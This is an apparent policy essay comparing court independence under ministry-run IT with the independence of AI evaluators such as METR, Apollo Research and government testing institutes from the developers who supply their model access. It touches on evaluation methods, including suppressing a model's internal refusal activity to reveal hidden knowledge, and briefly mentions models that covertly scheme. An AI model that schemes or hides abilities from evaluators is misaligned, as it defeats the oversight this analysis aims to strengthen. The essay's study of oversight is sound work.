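# Independence of Overseers Who Rely on Infrastructure Run by Those They Oversee: Courts and AI Evaluators Compared

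## Courts, AI evaluators and the infrastructure they rely on

An overseer is a body that checks another's conduct, such as a court, a regulator, an auditor or an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Overseers need infrastructure (computers, networks, software, staff, premises, data and access), which the party they oversee sometimes supplies. The overseer may then be legally independent even though the overseen party can read its files, slow its work or shut it out.

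Judges in the German state of Hesse went to court because a data-processing agency answering to the finance ministry ran the network that held their draft judgments. In 2011, Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed the arrangement to continue, subject to rules on who could look at the judges' documents.

In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). The institute had typically tested models before their release, but it had no legal power to demand access to them.

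The Hessian judges objected to a capacity to interfere with the overseer, whether or not anyone had used it. In the British case, if the reports are right, someone used such a capacity.

### What running a court involves

Judges decide cases, but other people manage the court's budget, staff, buildings and case files, assign cases to judges, and run the IT systems that most of this work now depends on. Whoever controls any of these has some influence over the court. A ministry that assigns cases could steer a sensitive one towards a friendly judge. A ministry whose technicians run the document server could read a judgment before the judge has signed it. Governments also have reason to look, because they are constantly in court. Their prosecutors bring criminal cases, and people sue over their tax, planning and asylum decisions.

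The Consultative Council of European Judges (CCJE), which advises the Council of Europe, took up the IT side of this in an opinion, the CCJE's *Justice and information technologies (IT)* (2011). The judges saw a risk to justice in "over dependence on technology and on those who control it", and they asked for several specific protections:

- Case registers, files, preparatory notes and drafts need proper data security, and within the court only people who need them for their work should have access.
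- No authority should send judges templates or instructions on the form or content of decisions because the IT system happens to need them. The system should adapt to the judges' practice.
- Courts need an alternative for maintenance periods and breakdowns, so that even a short outage does not stop them from taking decisions.
- Judges must keep the power to order original documents and to hear witnesses, and security requirements must not stand in the way.

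This is a statement of principle. It names no court where a ministry misused an IT system. Judges wrote it, and they have an interest in controlling their own tools. It is useful here as a list of the places where pressure could enter.

Countries administer their courts in three main ways. In Germany and Austria, justice ministries do most of the work. The US federal courts run themselves, through a conference of senior judges and an administrative office that works for it. Sweden and Ireland have a separate agency. When a ministry runs the courts, parliament can hold a minister to account for the money, but the executive controls infrastructure used by the judges who oversee it. Judges who run their own courts avoid that problem but take on a good deal of management. An agency's independence depends largely on who appoints its leaders and who sets its budget. For IT, the Consultative Council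 of European Judges (CCJE) preferred a council for the judiciary or an equivalent independent body, and wanted judges to take an active part in decisions whichever body was in charge.

The model of court administration does not fully determine how independent judges are. A judiciary that manages its own budget may still rent server space from a government data centre. Removing the ministry from court administration protects institutional independence, the freedom of the court as a whole from outside control of its work, but does not necessarily protect individual independence, the freedom of each judge from control by others, including senior judges. Case-management software records how fast each judge works. The CCJE accepted that such data can be used in evaluating judges, but did not want it to be the only basis for analysing one judge's work.

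### Who oversees AI developers

The companies that build AI models have far fewer overseers than a government does, and most of these overseers can only advise.

Some AI evaluators are private organisations. METR and Apollo Research are external evaluators, meaning that they test a developer's models from outside the company. METR, a US nonprofit, measures among other things how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, and has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company whose charter sets a public purpose alongside profit (Apollo Research, 2026).

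According to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a body of leading developers, gives third-party evaluators three functions: to confirm that the developer's own evaluations are sound, to test its claims with independent methods, and to add to its capacity. These functions complement the developer's internal work but give evaluators no say over release. A developer can still launch a model after an evaluator reports an alarming result.

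An AI auditor tests models, as an evaluator does, and also verifies a developer's claims and practices against a standard. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes such audits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, told Fortune that AI companies "kind of write their own rules" and that nobody forces them to work with outside experts (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026).

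Governments have set up their own testing institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff. It evaluates models, studies safeguards and informs policymakers. By Hurel and colleagues' count, it assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It does not license models and cannot block them. Its early access depends on cooperation, which had already faltered once before the White House's reported request. In early September 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described the first pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model that left the institute out.

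Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a part of the Commerce Department that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new name fits an order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked its staff to report there informally. So an overseer can depend on its own government as well as on the developers. Some observers think closeness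 to the president could benefit the centre by bringing it more prominence and perhaps more money.

US law gives CAISSI no veto either. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their hacking abilities. That decision does not stop a release, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. The framework's terms are hard for outsiders to judge because the White House finalised it in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for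 testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the same director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside validation.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the exception. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the Commission can require documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model and demand access to do so. It can also fine the developer and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers put the AI Office closer to a court than to METR, which can only ask developers to cooperate. A court's judgment binds the ministry that runs its servers, and the judge can order that ministry to produce a document. The AI Office can likewise give orders to the companies whose technology it needs to inspect.

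But legal powers do not give a regulator the means to use them. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract to help the AI Office with methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it runs its tests partly on free usage from the developers. A regulator with strong powers may therefore depend indirectly on the goodwill of the companies it regulates.

### What the overseers take from developers

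An external evaluator may need six things that a developer controls or can supply.

- Model access. Before release, the developer alone has the model. An evaluator without early access must wait for the public version, whose safety filters can hide what the model is able to do and whose usage limits may allow too few queries for a statistically sound result. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, make the further point that dangerous abilities then come to light only when users already have them.
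- Technical information. This includes what went into the training data, how the developer will deploy the model, what its own tests found and which safeguards it has built. Sometimes the evaluator gets very little. In one case OpenAI gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. An assurance like that gives the evaluator nothing to examine.
- Time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. External evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, as Charnock and colleagues report. In one to three weeks an evaluator can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but will usually lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.
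- Compute or credits. Large tests consume a lot of processing, which developers meter in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but makes use of "significant free tokens".
- Software. Evaluators reach a closed model through the developer's interface, and they may also borrow their tests. The lender need not be a developer: in October 2026 Scale, a private company that sells data and testing services to the AI industry, published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISSI, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
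- Money. METR also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Apollo Research pointed to fast-growing market demand for its research and evaluations when it changed its legal form, and it is setting up a separate team to build safety products. Two months earlier it had published its rules on conflicts of interest, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

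These needs interact, since a generous grant of credits is of little use to an evaluator who has four days to spend it. More time also has a drawback. Developers keep changing a model up to its release, so over 20 business days the version being tested may drift away from the one the public will get, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Model access comes in degrees. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could help a novice make a toxic gas.

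An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers. If the model refuses, the evaluator cannot tell from the refusal alone whether the model lacks the knowledge or has it and habitually declines to answer. The evaluator can also miss rare answers. If the model has a 1% chance of naming the right ingredient on each try, an evaluator who asks a hundred times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing it (0.99^100).

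Grey-box access also gives the evaluator some of the model's internals, such as its output probabilities, which show how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. The evaluator can look up how likely the model is to name the ingredient instead of waiting for it to appear in a response.

With white-box access, an evaluator can see and modify all of the model's internals. They might find the internal activity that goes with refusing, suppress it and ask the question again. If the model then produces a competent recipe, it already contained the knowledge when it refused.

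The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are less clear than the names suggest. Charnock and colleagues count retraining a model on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, even though it changes the model. Their black-box category includes reading the model's written reasoning, switching off safety filters and testing a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An evaluator who can do all of this knows much more than one with only an ordinary chat window, yet both have "black-box access". Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents in white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues treat them separately as information. Reports that describe an evaluator's access as black-box or white-box therefore need to list what the evaluator could do.

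The EU's Code of Practice also leaves the matter open. It calls for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, without defining these terms. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the three terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, each with a corresponding amount of information. Under this proposal, a developer could meet the "best practice" standard by giving evaluators black-box access and minimal information, which they think might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

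Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and deeper access could, in the worst case, help someone recover its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. After workshops with evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies, Hurel and colleagues listed model theft first among seven security risks. Google, which has a stake in how much developers open up, supported the project, but Hurel and colleagues also argue that restricted access leaves evaluators without the information they need. European judges faced a similar conflict over court IT and put the overseer first. Their rule that security measures must not prevent a judge from seeing the original document has no equivalent for private evaluators.

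Deeper access can also increase an evaluator's dependence on the developer. To keep the weights safe, a developer may offer white-box tools through an interface on its own servers, or invite the evaluator to its offices. Either arrangement gives the evaluator a better view of the model, but could also let the developer see more of what the evaluator does. Apollo Research holds that meaningful external testing requires embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. This could well produce better findings, but it would also place the evaluator's staff in the developer's building and on its network, in roughly the same position as the Hessian judges.

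### The five checks

For both courts and AI evaluators, the same five questions cover the ways infrastructure can give the overseen party power over its overseer.

| Check | For a court | For an AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the overseer's files? | Can ministry technicians open draft judgments and notes? | Can the developer log the evaluator's test questions and results? |
| Who can choose what it sees? | Who assigns cases and decides what enters the case file? | Who picks the model version, settings and documents? |
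| Who can withdraw access? | Can the ministry cut off the network, staff or funds? | Can the developer, or someone with influence over it, refuse or revoke access? |
| Who can limit what it can examine? | Can anyone keep original documents or witnesses from the judge? | Is access black-box only, too short, or subject to tight usage limits? |
| Who controls its tools and results? | Who designs the templates and software, and who publishes judgments? | Who supplies the tests, and who approves what the evaluator publishes? |

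Each answer describes a particular arrangement and is a matter of degree, so the same overseer can do well on one check and badly on another. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence for its May 2026 risk report. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. On the fifth check, METR therefore controlled its conclusions but needed the companies' approval to disclose some of the evidence that readers would need to test them.

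The wording "who can" matters most for the third check. A developer's contractual promise not to revoke access would be only half of the answer, because the developer may be under pressure. The request about the British institute reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director in Washington, and a senior US official defended it to Politico by saying "they're American companies".

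## Choosing a legal test of independence

The five checks produce facts, for example that a developer can log an evaluator's test questions. An assessor then needs a standard for deciding whether such a fact makes the overseer less than independent. Courts have set such standards for themselves and for regulators, and the standards differ in what someone has to show. Some require proof of interference, meaning an act that affected the overseer's work. Others require only a capacity to interfere, even if unused. A third kind is based on appearance, meaning whether a sensible outsider who knew the facts would trust the overseer. Most of the leading judgments combine these approaches.

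### Canada: a short list of things a court must control

Walter Valente's criminal case in Ontario raised the question of whether provincial court judges were independent of the provincial government. The Supreme Court of Canada dismissed his appeal in *Walter Valente v. Her Majesty the Queen* on 19 December 1985, and Justice Le Dain's reasons set out what became the Canadian test. The court restated and applied the test in *Re Provincial Court Judges* (1997), a group of appeals from three provinces that had cut judges' pay.

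Le Dain separated impartiality, which is a state of mind, from independence, which concerns the court's status and its relations with others, above all the executive. To judge independence, one therefore looks at the rules that surround the judge. They have to supply three things:

- Security of tenure. The government can remove a judge only for a reason related to the judge's capacity to do the job, and only after a judicial inquiry that gives the judge a full hearing.
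- Financial security. The law establishes the judge's right to a salary, and the executive cannot interfere with that right in a way that affects the judge's independence.
- Administrative independence. The court controls the administrative decisions that "bear directly and immediately on the exercise of the judicial function".

Le Dain defined administrative independence narrowly. It covers the assignment of judges to cases, the court's sittings and case lists, the allocation of courtrooms, and the direction of the staff who carry out these tasks.

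A court must also look independent, because the guarantee of independence exists partly to maintain public confidence. It must look independent to a reasonable person who knows the relevant laws, their history and traditions, and who thinks the matter through realistically. In 1997 Chief Justice Lamer explained that this person must be able to see that the court has the three guarantees, and that appearance is not a separate requirement. A vague feeling that judges and the ministry are too close would therefore not be enough to find that the court lacks independence.

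Much of what a ministry does for a court falls outside Le Dain's list. On Prince Edward Island, the provincial court shared a building with Crown prosecutors and the attorney general's representatives, and its judges did not administer their own budget. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted both arrangements because the provincial court's offices were separate from the others in the building and preparing a budget does not bear directly and immediately on deciding cases. Lamer thought it might be desirable for judges to control their finances, but the constitution did not require it.

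Canada's senior judges have wanted more than this minimum. According to the foreword to the Canadian Judicial Council's *Alternative Models of Court Administration*, the council has long been aware that ministry-run administration is inefficient and challenges judicial independence. *Alternative Models*, which was written by consultants, recommended limited autonomy for the courts, with a commission.

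Even this narrow list has limited what a government can do. In 1994, Manitoba made public employees take ten unpaid days off to save money: seven Fridays in summer and three days at Christmas. The provincial court could not function without its clerks and other staff, so the chief judge closed it on those days, except for two courtrooms that dealt with people in custody. The province's defenders argued that the government would have supplied staff if she had asked. Lamer rejected this argument because the government had announced the days off on 24 March, almost two weeks before the chief judge's order, and a prosecutor had already had a trial moved from a Friday in July to late September. He concluded that the government had effectively forced the closure by withdrawing the staff. This was a breach whether or not the government wished to influence a case, and Lamer refused to accept deficit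 reduction as a justification. The court read the law as exempting the provincial court's staff.

Le Dain wrote his list before courts depended on computer networks, and it is unclear where a document server belongs. One could treat the server as part of the building, which the government may provide, or treat the technicians who run it as staff whom the court must direct. The Canadian Judicial Council's *Why Judicial Independence Matters* lists electronic filing and the management of court files among the subjects on which judges and ministries may cooperate, provided the cooperation preserves judicial independence, but that condition leaves open the hard question of what would preserve it.

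### The EU: a risk of influence is enough

The EU's highest court has set a stricter standard for data protection authorities, the regulators that check how companies and public bodies handle personal information. A 1995 directive required these authorities to act "with complete independence". In Germany, the authorities responsible for private companies were under the scrutiny of state governments, which could in principle influence the authorities' decisions, or even cancel and replace them.

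Germany replied that independence meant independence from the companies under supervision. The scrutiny came from within the same public administration and was meant to keep the authorities within the law. In *Commission v Germany* (2010), the European Court of Justice acknowledged that purpose but ruled against Germany, holding that the "mere risk" of political influence over the authorities' decisions was enough to hinder their independent work.

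The judges gave two reasons. The first was "prior compliance", meaning that an authority that knows how its superiors tend to decide may decide the same way before anyone asks it to. Requiring proof of an instruction would miss this, because there is no instruction to find. The second reason was trust. The authorities protect a fundamental right, so they and their decisions must remain above any suspicion of partiality.

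The authorities in this case supervised private companies, not the state governments. The Court of Justice explained why a government might still have an interest in the result. It might be a partner in the data processing, or want access to a company's database for its tax office or police. It might also want to go easy on companies that matter to the local economy. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which had joined the case against Germany, considered the judgment relevant to every such authority in the EU. The EDPS (2010) said that an authority must be independent of those it supervises and must also be outside government.

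Germany's most serious objection was that democracy requires officials with powers over citizens and companies to answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The judges accepted the democratic principle but thought that parliament had other ways to apply it. Parliament or the government can appoint an authority's leaders. Parliament can also define the authority's powers and require it to report, and the courts can review its decisions.

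*The Independence Illusion*, published in the legal technology publication SCL, criticised this. It said that even judges are not completely independent, since someone, probably from the state, would step in if a judge slept through the closing arguments. It also said that democracy requires a check on whether an authority has acted rationally, lawfully and proportionately. The example of the judge is fair, but it concerns gross misconduct, whereas Germany's scrutiny could reach the content of ordinary decisions. A superior who can replace a decision for being unlawful has considerable room to decide what the law means.

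### Three defects in Austria

Two years later, in *Commission v Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with an authority that got its staff and equipment from a body it supervised. That makes this judgment the closest of these to the problem of borrowed infrastructure.

Austria's Data Protection Commission had six members, who served five-year terms and could hold other jobs. The law declared them independent and free from instructions. The Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, supplied the commission's office and was also one of the bodies the commission supervised. The judges found three defects.

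The managing member, who ran the commission's daily business, was a federal official, in practice always from the Chancellery. He still had a superior in the civil service, who could supervise his work and encourage his promotion. The court thought that this could lead to prior compliance. Austria answered that the commission itself had decided, in its internal rules, to give the post to an official. The court rejected this argument because Austria had to guarantee the commission's independence by law.

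The office's staff were officials of the Chancellery, which supervised them. Austria argued that this was harmless because the staff only carried out the members' decisions. The court considered how the commission worked in practice. Part-time members with a heavy workload rely on their staff for much of their work, so the staff's loyalties could affect the decisions.

The Chancellor had a right to information about the commission's work. Austria described this right as a link between an autonomous body and parliament that gave the Chancellor no influence. The court objected that the right covered all aspects of the commission's work, at all times and without conditions.

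Freedom from instructions did not cure these defects, because each could affect the commission's work without an instruction. A managing member who wants promotion and staff who will return to the Chancellery can work out what would please their superiors. Members who know that the Chancellor can ask about any file may handle a sensitive one more cautiously. The Court of Justice called freedom from instructions an essential condition, but held that it could not protect the commission from indirect influence. The court did not require proof that such influence had occurred and, as the EDPS (2012) noted, did not comment on the commission's activities as such.

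The judgment set looser requirements for money and equipment. A data protection authority can come under a ministry's budget. A ministry can also supply its staff and equipment, as long as this does not prevent the authority from acting with complete independence. Austria went wrong by leaving the Chancellery in charge of the staff it had supplied and giving the Chancellery's head an unlimited view of their work.

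### Supervision of German judges and the Strasbourg court

Section 26 of the German Judges Act permits official supervision of a judge only to the extent that it does not impair the judge's independence. A judge who objects to a specific supervisory measure can challenge it in a service court, a special court for disputes over judges' service, but must persuade the court that the measure impairs independence. Of the tests discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring proof of interference.

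It is not a pure example, because the service courts interpret "measure" broadly enough to include steps that affect a judge's work only indirectly. The Hessian judges could therefore use the procedure to challenge how an agency ran their network.

German and EU law can lead to different results on the same facts. Germany supported Austria in the data protection case and argued that German constitutional case law accepts limited supervision even of courts. It said such supervision only ensures that people do their duty and gives no influence over the substance of their work. The Court of Justice replied that it could not rule out indirect influence by the managing member's superior.

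The European Court of Human Rights gives more weight to appearances. In Campbell and Fell v United Kingdom (1984), it considered how a tribunal's members are appointed, how long they serve, what protects them from outside pressure, and whether the tribunal appears independent. The court relied on appearance in Sramek v Austria (1984). A tribunal on land sales in Tyrol included a civil servant whose superior represented the regional government, which was a party to the case. The superior had no right to instruct him on the case, and nothing indicated that he had. The court still found a violation, because a party could legitimately doubt the independence of a tribunal member who was subordinate to the other side.

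### One evaluator under four tests

Suppose an external evaluator is testing an unreleased model for its ability to help with cyberattacks. The model's weights stay with the developer, so every question and answer passes through the developer's servers. The contract forbids the developer's staff from reading this traffic, but no outsider can check whether they comply. The developer can end the contract with a week's notice, but the evaluator chooses which questions to ask and when.

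| Test | What an assessor looks for | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of interference (section 26, read strictly) | An act that affected the evaluation | Passes | Evidence that staff read the questions and acted on them |
| Capacity to interfere (the EU data protection cases) | A power that could influence the evaluation | Fails | Limits that remove the power or confine it closely |
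| Objective guarantees (the Canadian test) | Tenure, secure pay, and control of the work itself | Fails because of the week's notice; the servers alone might pass | A fixed term and secure funding |
| Appearance (Strasbourg) | A doubt that an informed outsider could justify | Probably fails | Access terms and logs that an outsider can check |

Passing the proof test means little here. A developer that read the questions could train the model to refuse those requests, or prepare a rebuttal before the evaluator published anything. The evidence would be on the developer's own servers, which the evaluator could not search. The proof test works better when the overseer can order the party it oversees to hand over records, as a court often can.

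Under the capacity test, the contractual promise has the same weakness as the Austrian members' freedom from instructions. It is worth having, but it leaves the developer's power in place. The week's notice adds to the problem, since an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a motive to leave out an embarrassing experiment. The Austrian judgment suggests a partial remedy. The Chancellor's right to information failed because it was unconditional and covered everything. A developer could open the traffic only when there are signs of model theft, and tell the evaluator each time. The judges did not say whether such a limited right would pass, but it would lack both features they criticised.

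Relying on the developer's servers is less of a problem under the Canadian test. An evaluator that chooses its questions, sets its timetable and directs its own staff controls roughly what Le Dain thought a court must control. The developer's computers could then count as premises, like the shared building on Prince Edward Island. That would change if the developer took the servers offline for three of the evaluator's ten working days, even for innocent maintenance. The Manitoba government's court closures violated judicial independence even though they weren't meant to influence any verdict.

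Under the appearance test, the result depends on what the observer knows. Someone who has seen only the evaluator's name on a report may assume that the evaluator is independent, while someone who has heard only that the developer hosts the tests may assume that it isn't. The informed observer of the Canadian and Strasbourg cases would want the contract, the access terms and some way to verify them. Without these, the evaluator could be working freely and still be unable to show it.

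### Does the comparison with courts hold?

These tests come from disputes about judges and public authorities, and AI evaluators differ from both in ways that affect how much of the reasoning applies to them.

Most AI evaluations, unlike court judgments, bind nobody, which weakens the legal basis for applying these tests of independence to evaluators. People have a right to an independent judge because a judge can imprison them or take their property, and the phrase "complete independence" comes from a directive about personal data. An AI evaluator can use the reasoning behind these rules but not their legal force. In practice, however, independence matters more to an evaluator, because an evaluation has an effect only if people believe it, while a ministry has to obey a judgment even if the public distrusts the judge. Germany's argument about democracy is also much weaker when the overseer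 is a private body such as METR, which has no powers over anyone. It applies in full to the European AI Office, which does have such powers, but so do the answers from the German case: parliamentary control over the regulator's powers, public reporting and review by courts.

Judges have tenure, while evaluators often have short contracts, so rulings that condemned dependence apply even more strongly to evaluators. Austria's commissioners had five-year terms and a statutory freedom from instructions, and the Court of Justice still found them too exposed. An evaluator whom a developer can drop next month is more exposed than they were. Rulings that tolerated dependence apply less well to evaluators. A Canadian court may share a building with prosecutors, but the law must also protect its judges' tenure and pay. An evaluator who works in a developer's building may have neither protection, so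 the Canadian ruling offers little support for that arrangement. However, an evaluator can turn down a job on bad terms and say publicly why, which a judge cannot normally do with a case. This may give a well-known evaluator some leverage.

Court cases are a weaker guide to how much access an evaluator should get, because developers have trade secrets, while a ministry that hosts a court's files has no comparable commercial reason to keep material from the judge. The risk of theft can justify keeping the weights on the developer's servers, but it does not justify letting the developer's product team read the evaluator's notes, and the comparison with courts remains strong on that question. The directive in the data protection cases also included a way to reconcile secrecy with oversight. As the Court of Justice recounted, it gave the authorities access to the data they needed and bound their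 staff to professional secrecy, even after they left.

The Canadian Judicial Council describes governments as frequent parties to court cases, but judges also hear cases in which the ministry has no stake, such as divorces and disputes between neighbours. A developer has a stake in every evaluation of its own models. If judges need protection from a ministry that is only sometimes a party, evaluators need at least as much protection from developers, which considerably strengthens the case for applying a judicial test of independence to them.

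The German data protection case fits a different relationship, the one between a government and its own testing institute. The US testing centre belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business, and the judges in Luxembourg worried about this kind of interest in favouring important companies. The White House office's reported request for informal reports from the centre's staff also partly resembles the Austrian Chancellor's right to information, though that right was written into law.

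### Which test to use

An assessor should choose a test of independence before looking at the facts, because the same evaluator can pass one test and fail another. An assessor who chooses afterward can too easily pick the test that gives the verdict they prefer.

Capacity to interfere is the best default test for the five checks. An assessor can apply it by examining contracts, permissions and technical settings, without having to catch anyone interfering. It also accounts for evaluators who comply before any interference occurs, which is likely to be common where an evaluator depends on one company for its next job.

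The obvious objection is that almost everyone would fail. Before release the developer alone has the model, so it always has some power over the people who test it. A standard that condemns every pre-deployment evaluation equally cannot distinguish a careful arrangement from a careless one. The Court of Justice avoided this result in the Austrian case by accepting that a ministry could supply an authority's staff and equipment, and then examining what control came with them. An AI assessor can do the same by asking three things about each power that a check reveals:

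- Does it reach the evaluator's own work, such as its questions, notes or choice of methods, or only the equipment?
- Does it have limits and conditions that someone other than the developer can verify?
- Do the people doing the evaluation depend on whoever holds the power for their pay, promotion or next contract?

A developer that can switch off its servers only in an emergency, after giving notice and recording the reason, scores better than one that can read everything at any time, though both can interfere to some extent.

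The Canadian list is useful as a minimum. An evaluator that cannot choose its own tests, decide when to run them or direct the people who carry them out does not control the evaluation, and scoring well on other measures of independence should not make up for that.

An accusation should require proof of interference. An assessor who finds that a developer could have swapped the model can call the evaluation dependent, but has no grounds to say that the developer cheated. Appearance matters most when an evaluator decides what to publish about its own working conditions, because readers cannot judge an arrangement they do not know about. Appearance also has legal weight for a regulator that can impose fines. A company that loses a case may go to court over the regulator's ties to a competitor, and under the Strasbourg approach to tribunals it could succeed without showing that the competitor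 had ever asked the regulator for anything.

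## Checking who can read the overseer's files

Every overseer has files it does not want the overseen party to see yet, such as draft findings, notes on weak evidence and questions for next week. A party that can read them can prepare its reply, tidy up whatever the overseer will examine next, or apply pressure before a decision is final. This check covers everyone who can open the files, which often includes people who do not have permission.

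### The Hessian network case

The Hessian judges' case was about the HZD, the finance administration's data-processing agency, which ran the IT of all the state's authorities. *Rechtswissenschaftliches Gutachten Los 1 für die Regierungskommission „Mehr Sicherheit für Nordrhein-Westfalen“*, Sanders's legal opinion for a state commission, describes some protections in this arrangement. The justice system's network was technically separate from the rest of the government's, and judges' documents stayed on servers in the courts. The justice minister supervised the HZD's work for the justice system, and the courts supervised the handling of case data.

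None of this limited what the network's administrators were technically able to do. They handled user support, software, e-mail and internet access, and their accounts let them open any document on the network and see records of users' activity. They had no legal authority to read a judge's drafts, but several presiding judges objected to their being able to do so at all. These judges argued that the executive could monitor judges without their noticing and might eventually control how they reached their decisions, so the state could not lawfully run such a network.

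A service court dismissed the judges' claim in July 2008. In April 2010 Hesse's service court of appeal also accepted that an outside agency could run the network, but set two conditions. The state had to lay down binding rules on handling documents from the judges' decision-making, to stop outsiders reading them without authority. The justice minister and elected representatives of the judges had to check compliance together, as equals. The appeal judges did not require Hesse to separate the courts' network and technicians from the rest of the administration, according to the explanatory notes in the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag's *Entwurf eines IT-Gesetzes für die Justiz des Landes Schleswig-Holstein* (2015), a bill from another German state.

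The Federal Court of Justice upheld the decision on 6 October 2011, in case RiZ(R) 7/10. According to Sanders, the court reasoned that supervising judges includes observing them and checking that they do not misuse their equipment. Observation becomes unlawful when it comes with measures intended to influence a judge's decisions or capable of doing so, for example through psychological pressure. The HZD's administrators could access judges' documents, but they had this access to keep the network running. Apart from possible errors in rare cases, the court saw no concrete sign that anyone had used the network to check the content of judges' work. It therefore did not believe that the mere possibility of such checks would lead judges to use the network less than they thought proper.

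The case lasted so long that only one of the judges was still in office when the Federal Constitutional Court dealt with it. On 17 January 2013 the court declined to take up her complaint, but it described when such a complaint could succeed. The executive might be exerting forbidden influence if a level-headed judge would avoid the equipment provided for the job because they felt watched and had no control over it. In Hesse, the executive had no right to see the documents. The rules barred administrators from passing them on, and the administrators appeared to comply.

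The judges lost their main claim but still got the two conditions, which became final with the judgment. The conditions' legal weight is less certain. The Federal Court of Justice took them into account when it found no interference, but it did not decide whether they were necessary, because that question was not part of the appeal. The ruling therefore supports an executive-run network that has such rules but offers little guidance on one that lacks them.

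The reasoning also has a weak point, because the Hessian judges were worried about monitoring they would not notice, and the federal judges answered that there was no sign of any. They added that supervising authorities throughout the German justice system could in theory access judges' documents, which makes the arrangement common but not necessarily safe. The Hessian judges would have had a stronger case under the capacity test from the EU's data protection judgments, since the administrators could read everything and worked for the executive.

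The Constitutional Court's question about the level-headed judge is more useful to an assessor because it concerns the effect on the overseer, so nobody has to catch a technician reading files. Berlit (2012), in *Richterliche Unabhängigkeit und elektronische Akte*, reached a similar view of court IT. He wrote that even unintended effects can interfere with independence, and that the problem usually lies in design details such as access rights and logging, which can deter judges from using their computers as much as they think right.

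### Rules for administrators and a say for judges

On 16 December 2011, Hesse passed a law that created an IT office for the justice system, gave the justice side the supervision it needed over the HZD, and set up a control commission of elected judges, prosecutors and Rechtspfleger (court officers who make some decisions themselves). Judges' associations criticised the law. According to a paper filed with its parliament, Schleswig-Holstein took this criticism into account and gave its own planned commission considerably more powers.

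Schleswig-Holstein had a harder problem because its government cannot direct its IT provider's work the way Hesse could direct the HZD's. The provider, Dataport, is a public body shared by six German states, and the government may check only whether Dataport obeys the law and performs its tasks. The state therefore had to protect judges through a statute and contracts. The government thought that an internal decree, which would have amounted to a promise about its own behaviour, would not satisfy the Hessian ruling. It also rejected a separate IT service for the courts because it was cutting staff and could not provide the posts.

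The Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag received the resulting bill in July 2015. Its main rules on access were these:

- Only designated people hold administrator accounts, and the rules must say when anyone else may have one.
- Administrators may not read judges' documents or pass them on. They also may not pass on metadata (data about a document, such as when someone edited it) or records of how judges use their computers.
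- There are exceptions for supervision under existing law and for work that is indispensable to running the system. For documents in a pending case, the supervision exception applies only where there is no other way.
- The provider logs every access and reports it to the justice ministry at once. If the administrator opened a document that belongs to an identifiable judge, the ministry must tell that judge.
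- A commission of five judges, a prosecutor and a Rechtspfleger can enter the provider's premises, see its files, demand corrections and lodge a formal objection.

The Schleswig-Holstein bill would have protected metadata in its own right, which goes further than older case law. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice accepted a telephone system that automatically recorded metadata about every call a judge made but did not let anyone listen in. The court thought that only petty use of these records might impair judicial independence.

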